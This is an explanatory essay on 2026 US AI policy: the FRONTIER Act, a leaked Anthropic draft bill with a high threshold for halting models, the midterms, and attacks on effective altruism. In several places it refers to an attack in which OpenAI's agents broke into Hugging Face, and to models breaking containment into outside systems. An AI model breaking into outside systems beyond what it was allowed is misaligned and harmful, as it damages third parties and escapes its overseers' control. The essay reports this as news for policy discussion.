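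In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, but only for three years. One safety group thought the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the largest models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside reviews. In exchange, the federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

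Anthropic showed a few congressional offices a draft bill that rivalled the FRONTIER Act, and the draft later leaked. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* summarises its terms. The table compares the draft with the earlier bills.

| Bill | Outside audits | Who could stop a dangerous model | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Every year | A court, at the request of California's attorney general | None |
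| SB 53 (signed in 2025) | Not required | Nobody, under this law | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Required | The federal government, in an emergency | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft (autumn 2026) | Required, by evaluators the companies may pay | A federal judge, at the request of the Commerce Department | Overrides the same rules, and apparently some state powers to halt a model |

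Under Anthropic's draft, a judge could halt a model only if it posed an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Mowshowitz collected reactions to the draft in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had a different name when it sponsored SB 1047, was "viscerally angry". He thought the bill would protect people less than existing law does, because it would weaken the states' power to suspend a dangerous model and make it very hard for the federal government to suspend one.

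Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law, was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable." He preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, but thought the draft was weaker overall. He was also troubled that the government would not license the auditors, because companies could then choose whichever auditor gave them the least trouble, and auditors would compete to be lenient.

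The best defence of the draft, which Bullock also suggested, is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a broad power to shut down models. Anthropic had good reason to worry about that in the autumn of 2026. But a court can check for abuse without requiring such strong proof of imminent disaster.

The Hugging Face attack would have fallen below the threshold, since it killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the draft would require companies to report a model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems. So OpenAI would have had to report the attack, but the government could have stopped the model only by convincing a judge that something far worse was about to happen.

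Bores accused Anthropic of breaking the rule it had set out in June, that Congress should override state laws only with a federal system at least as strong as the one Anthropic was proposing. He thought the draft fell short. Cimino answered that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that some members of Congress would not support any bill that left the states entirely free to regulate. Mowshowitz thought it was foolish to offer those members a compromise just before an election that was likely to remove many of them.

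The election strengthened his argument. On 19 November Trahan announced that she was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia attacked the original bill's three-year limit on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wanted one national standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

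A stronger bill may still fail. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have 56 senators in the new Congress, so they would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Safety advocates may regret rejecting a weak law that the old Congress might have passed. But if that law had overridden state rules, advocates would have had trouble restoring those rules.

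### What the midterms show about AI

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes Democratic victories partly to anger over data centres. In Texas and Ohio, Democrats who had campaigned on the issue won the governorship and a Senate seat from Republicans. Wiener won a seat in the House, as did Manny Rutinel, who had championed AI regulation in Colorado's legislature.

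Some of this would have happened without AI. *US midterms*, in The Straits Times, points out that a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The question behind the 56% figure combined AI with data centres, so the result doesn't distinguish fear of superintelligence from fear of higher electricity bills.

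The results are also a poor test of the super PACs. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both networks spent heavily in the primaries but largely stayed out of the general election. The most conspicuous exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4 million and $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in a strongly Republican state.

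White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races in which the cryptocurrency and AI industries had spent money, and found that their side lost nine. The two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side in those races. But the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, in a race where the AI industry had little involvement. If both figures count that race in the same way, it accounts for about 86% of the losing money.

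The elections suggest that politicians can campaign for AI regulation and win. They are weaker evidence that voters want any particular law. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus. Even so, supporters of a bill have to win over both chambers and the president, so the industry can block it by persuading any one of them.

### The administration's campaign against effective altruism

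The White House began attacking effective altruism by name in the week after Amodei called for a slower pace. In mid-September, a Defense Department post read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted rules harmful to American competitiveness. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

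Later that month, a memo by a Trump political adviser outside the government circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and described Amodei as one of the people who built their network. The memo distorts beliefs that many effective altruists hold. They generally think a foreigner's life matters as much as a citizen's, and some donate to reduce the suffering of shrimp. Counting people equally is different from preferring foreigners, but a voter who wants Americans to come first may dislike it just as much.

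Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, according to The Free Press Journal. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), criticising the movement from the left, argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it gave them an excuse to hoard wealth. Both criticisms draw on the fact that a few very rich technology investors fund much of the movement's work.

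The political attacks on effective altruists are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Even if no effective altruist were credible, OpenAI's agents would still have broken into Hugging Face. Forlini describes the political attacks as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit worries about AI before Congress acts on them. If that was the aim, it had not succeeded by late September, when a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. One poll can't show whether the political attacks backfired, since people were also hearing about the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

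Effective altruist organisations have mostly replied by explaining themselves. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that its ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them sincerely, and that it could explain them better. Peter Singer (2026) was more combative in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, citing $1.4 billion in donations that GiveWell has directed to charities and expects to save more than 340,000 lives. He also cites The Economist as reporting that most people who know the movement's principles support it. But people who learn about a movement are more likely to be sympathetic to it, and the administration was addressing people who didn't know those principles.

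### Was the slowdown campaign coordinated?

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, went further than the White House memo. It claimed that effective altruists had premeditated a campaign for a government slowdown and had used the Hugging Face attack, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Coxon's resignation to carry it out.

Parts of the Review's account rest on public records. Two non-profits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, openly gave the letter organisational support. Encode's funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The Review also lists past jobs, friendships and donations that connect the people involved to effective altruism, though it gets some details wrong. For example, it says Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but its president is Max Tegmark.

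Its best evidence of planning is the timing of Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on a new account with no followers. Three people, including Calvin and Daniel Kokotajlo, shared the announcement within 15 minutes. Coxon had obviously arranged the interview beforehand, and he may well have told a few allies when to expect the post. People who resign in protest often do this so that their resignation gets noticed.

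The Review goes much further, treating a series of events over two months as the work of one network. Nobody has shown that effective altruists caused the first event, the attack by OpenAI's agents. The Review also presents the FRONTIER Act as part of the response, although Obernolte and Trahan had published the draft behind it more than a month before the attack. Altman and Musk also endorsed Amodei's essay, and neither takes orders from effective altruists. At the time, the president of Altman's company was funding the super PAC on the other side.

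Shared funding is weak evidence of a joint plan in this field, because Coefficient Giving provides most of the grants and two safety organisations chosen at random may well have the same main funder. Still, if several organisations with the same funder all say that AI is dangerous, journalists should not treat them as fully independent sources, and readers should know who funds them.

The people in the supposed network also oppose one another in public. Weeks after Calvin helped to spread Coxon's announcement, he denounced Anthropic's bill. They could still have worked together on the letter and the resignation, as campaigners with a shared goal usually do, and that would not be improper. To show that they had planned the whole sequence, the Review would need messages, payments or instructions linking each event to the next, and it published none.
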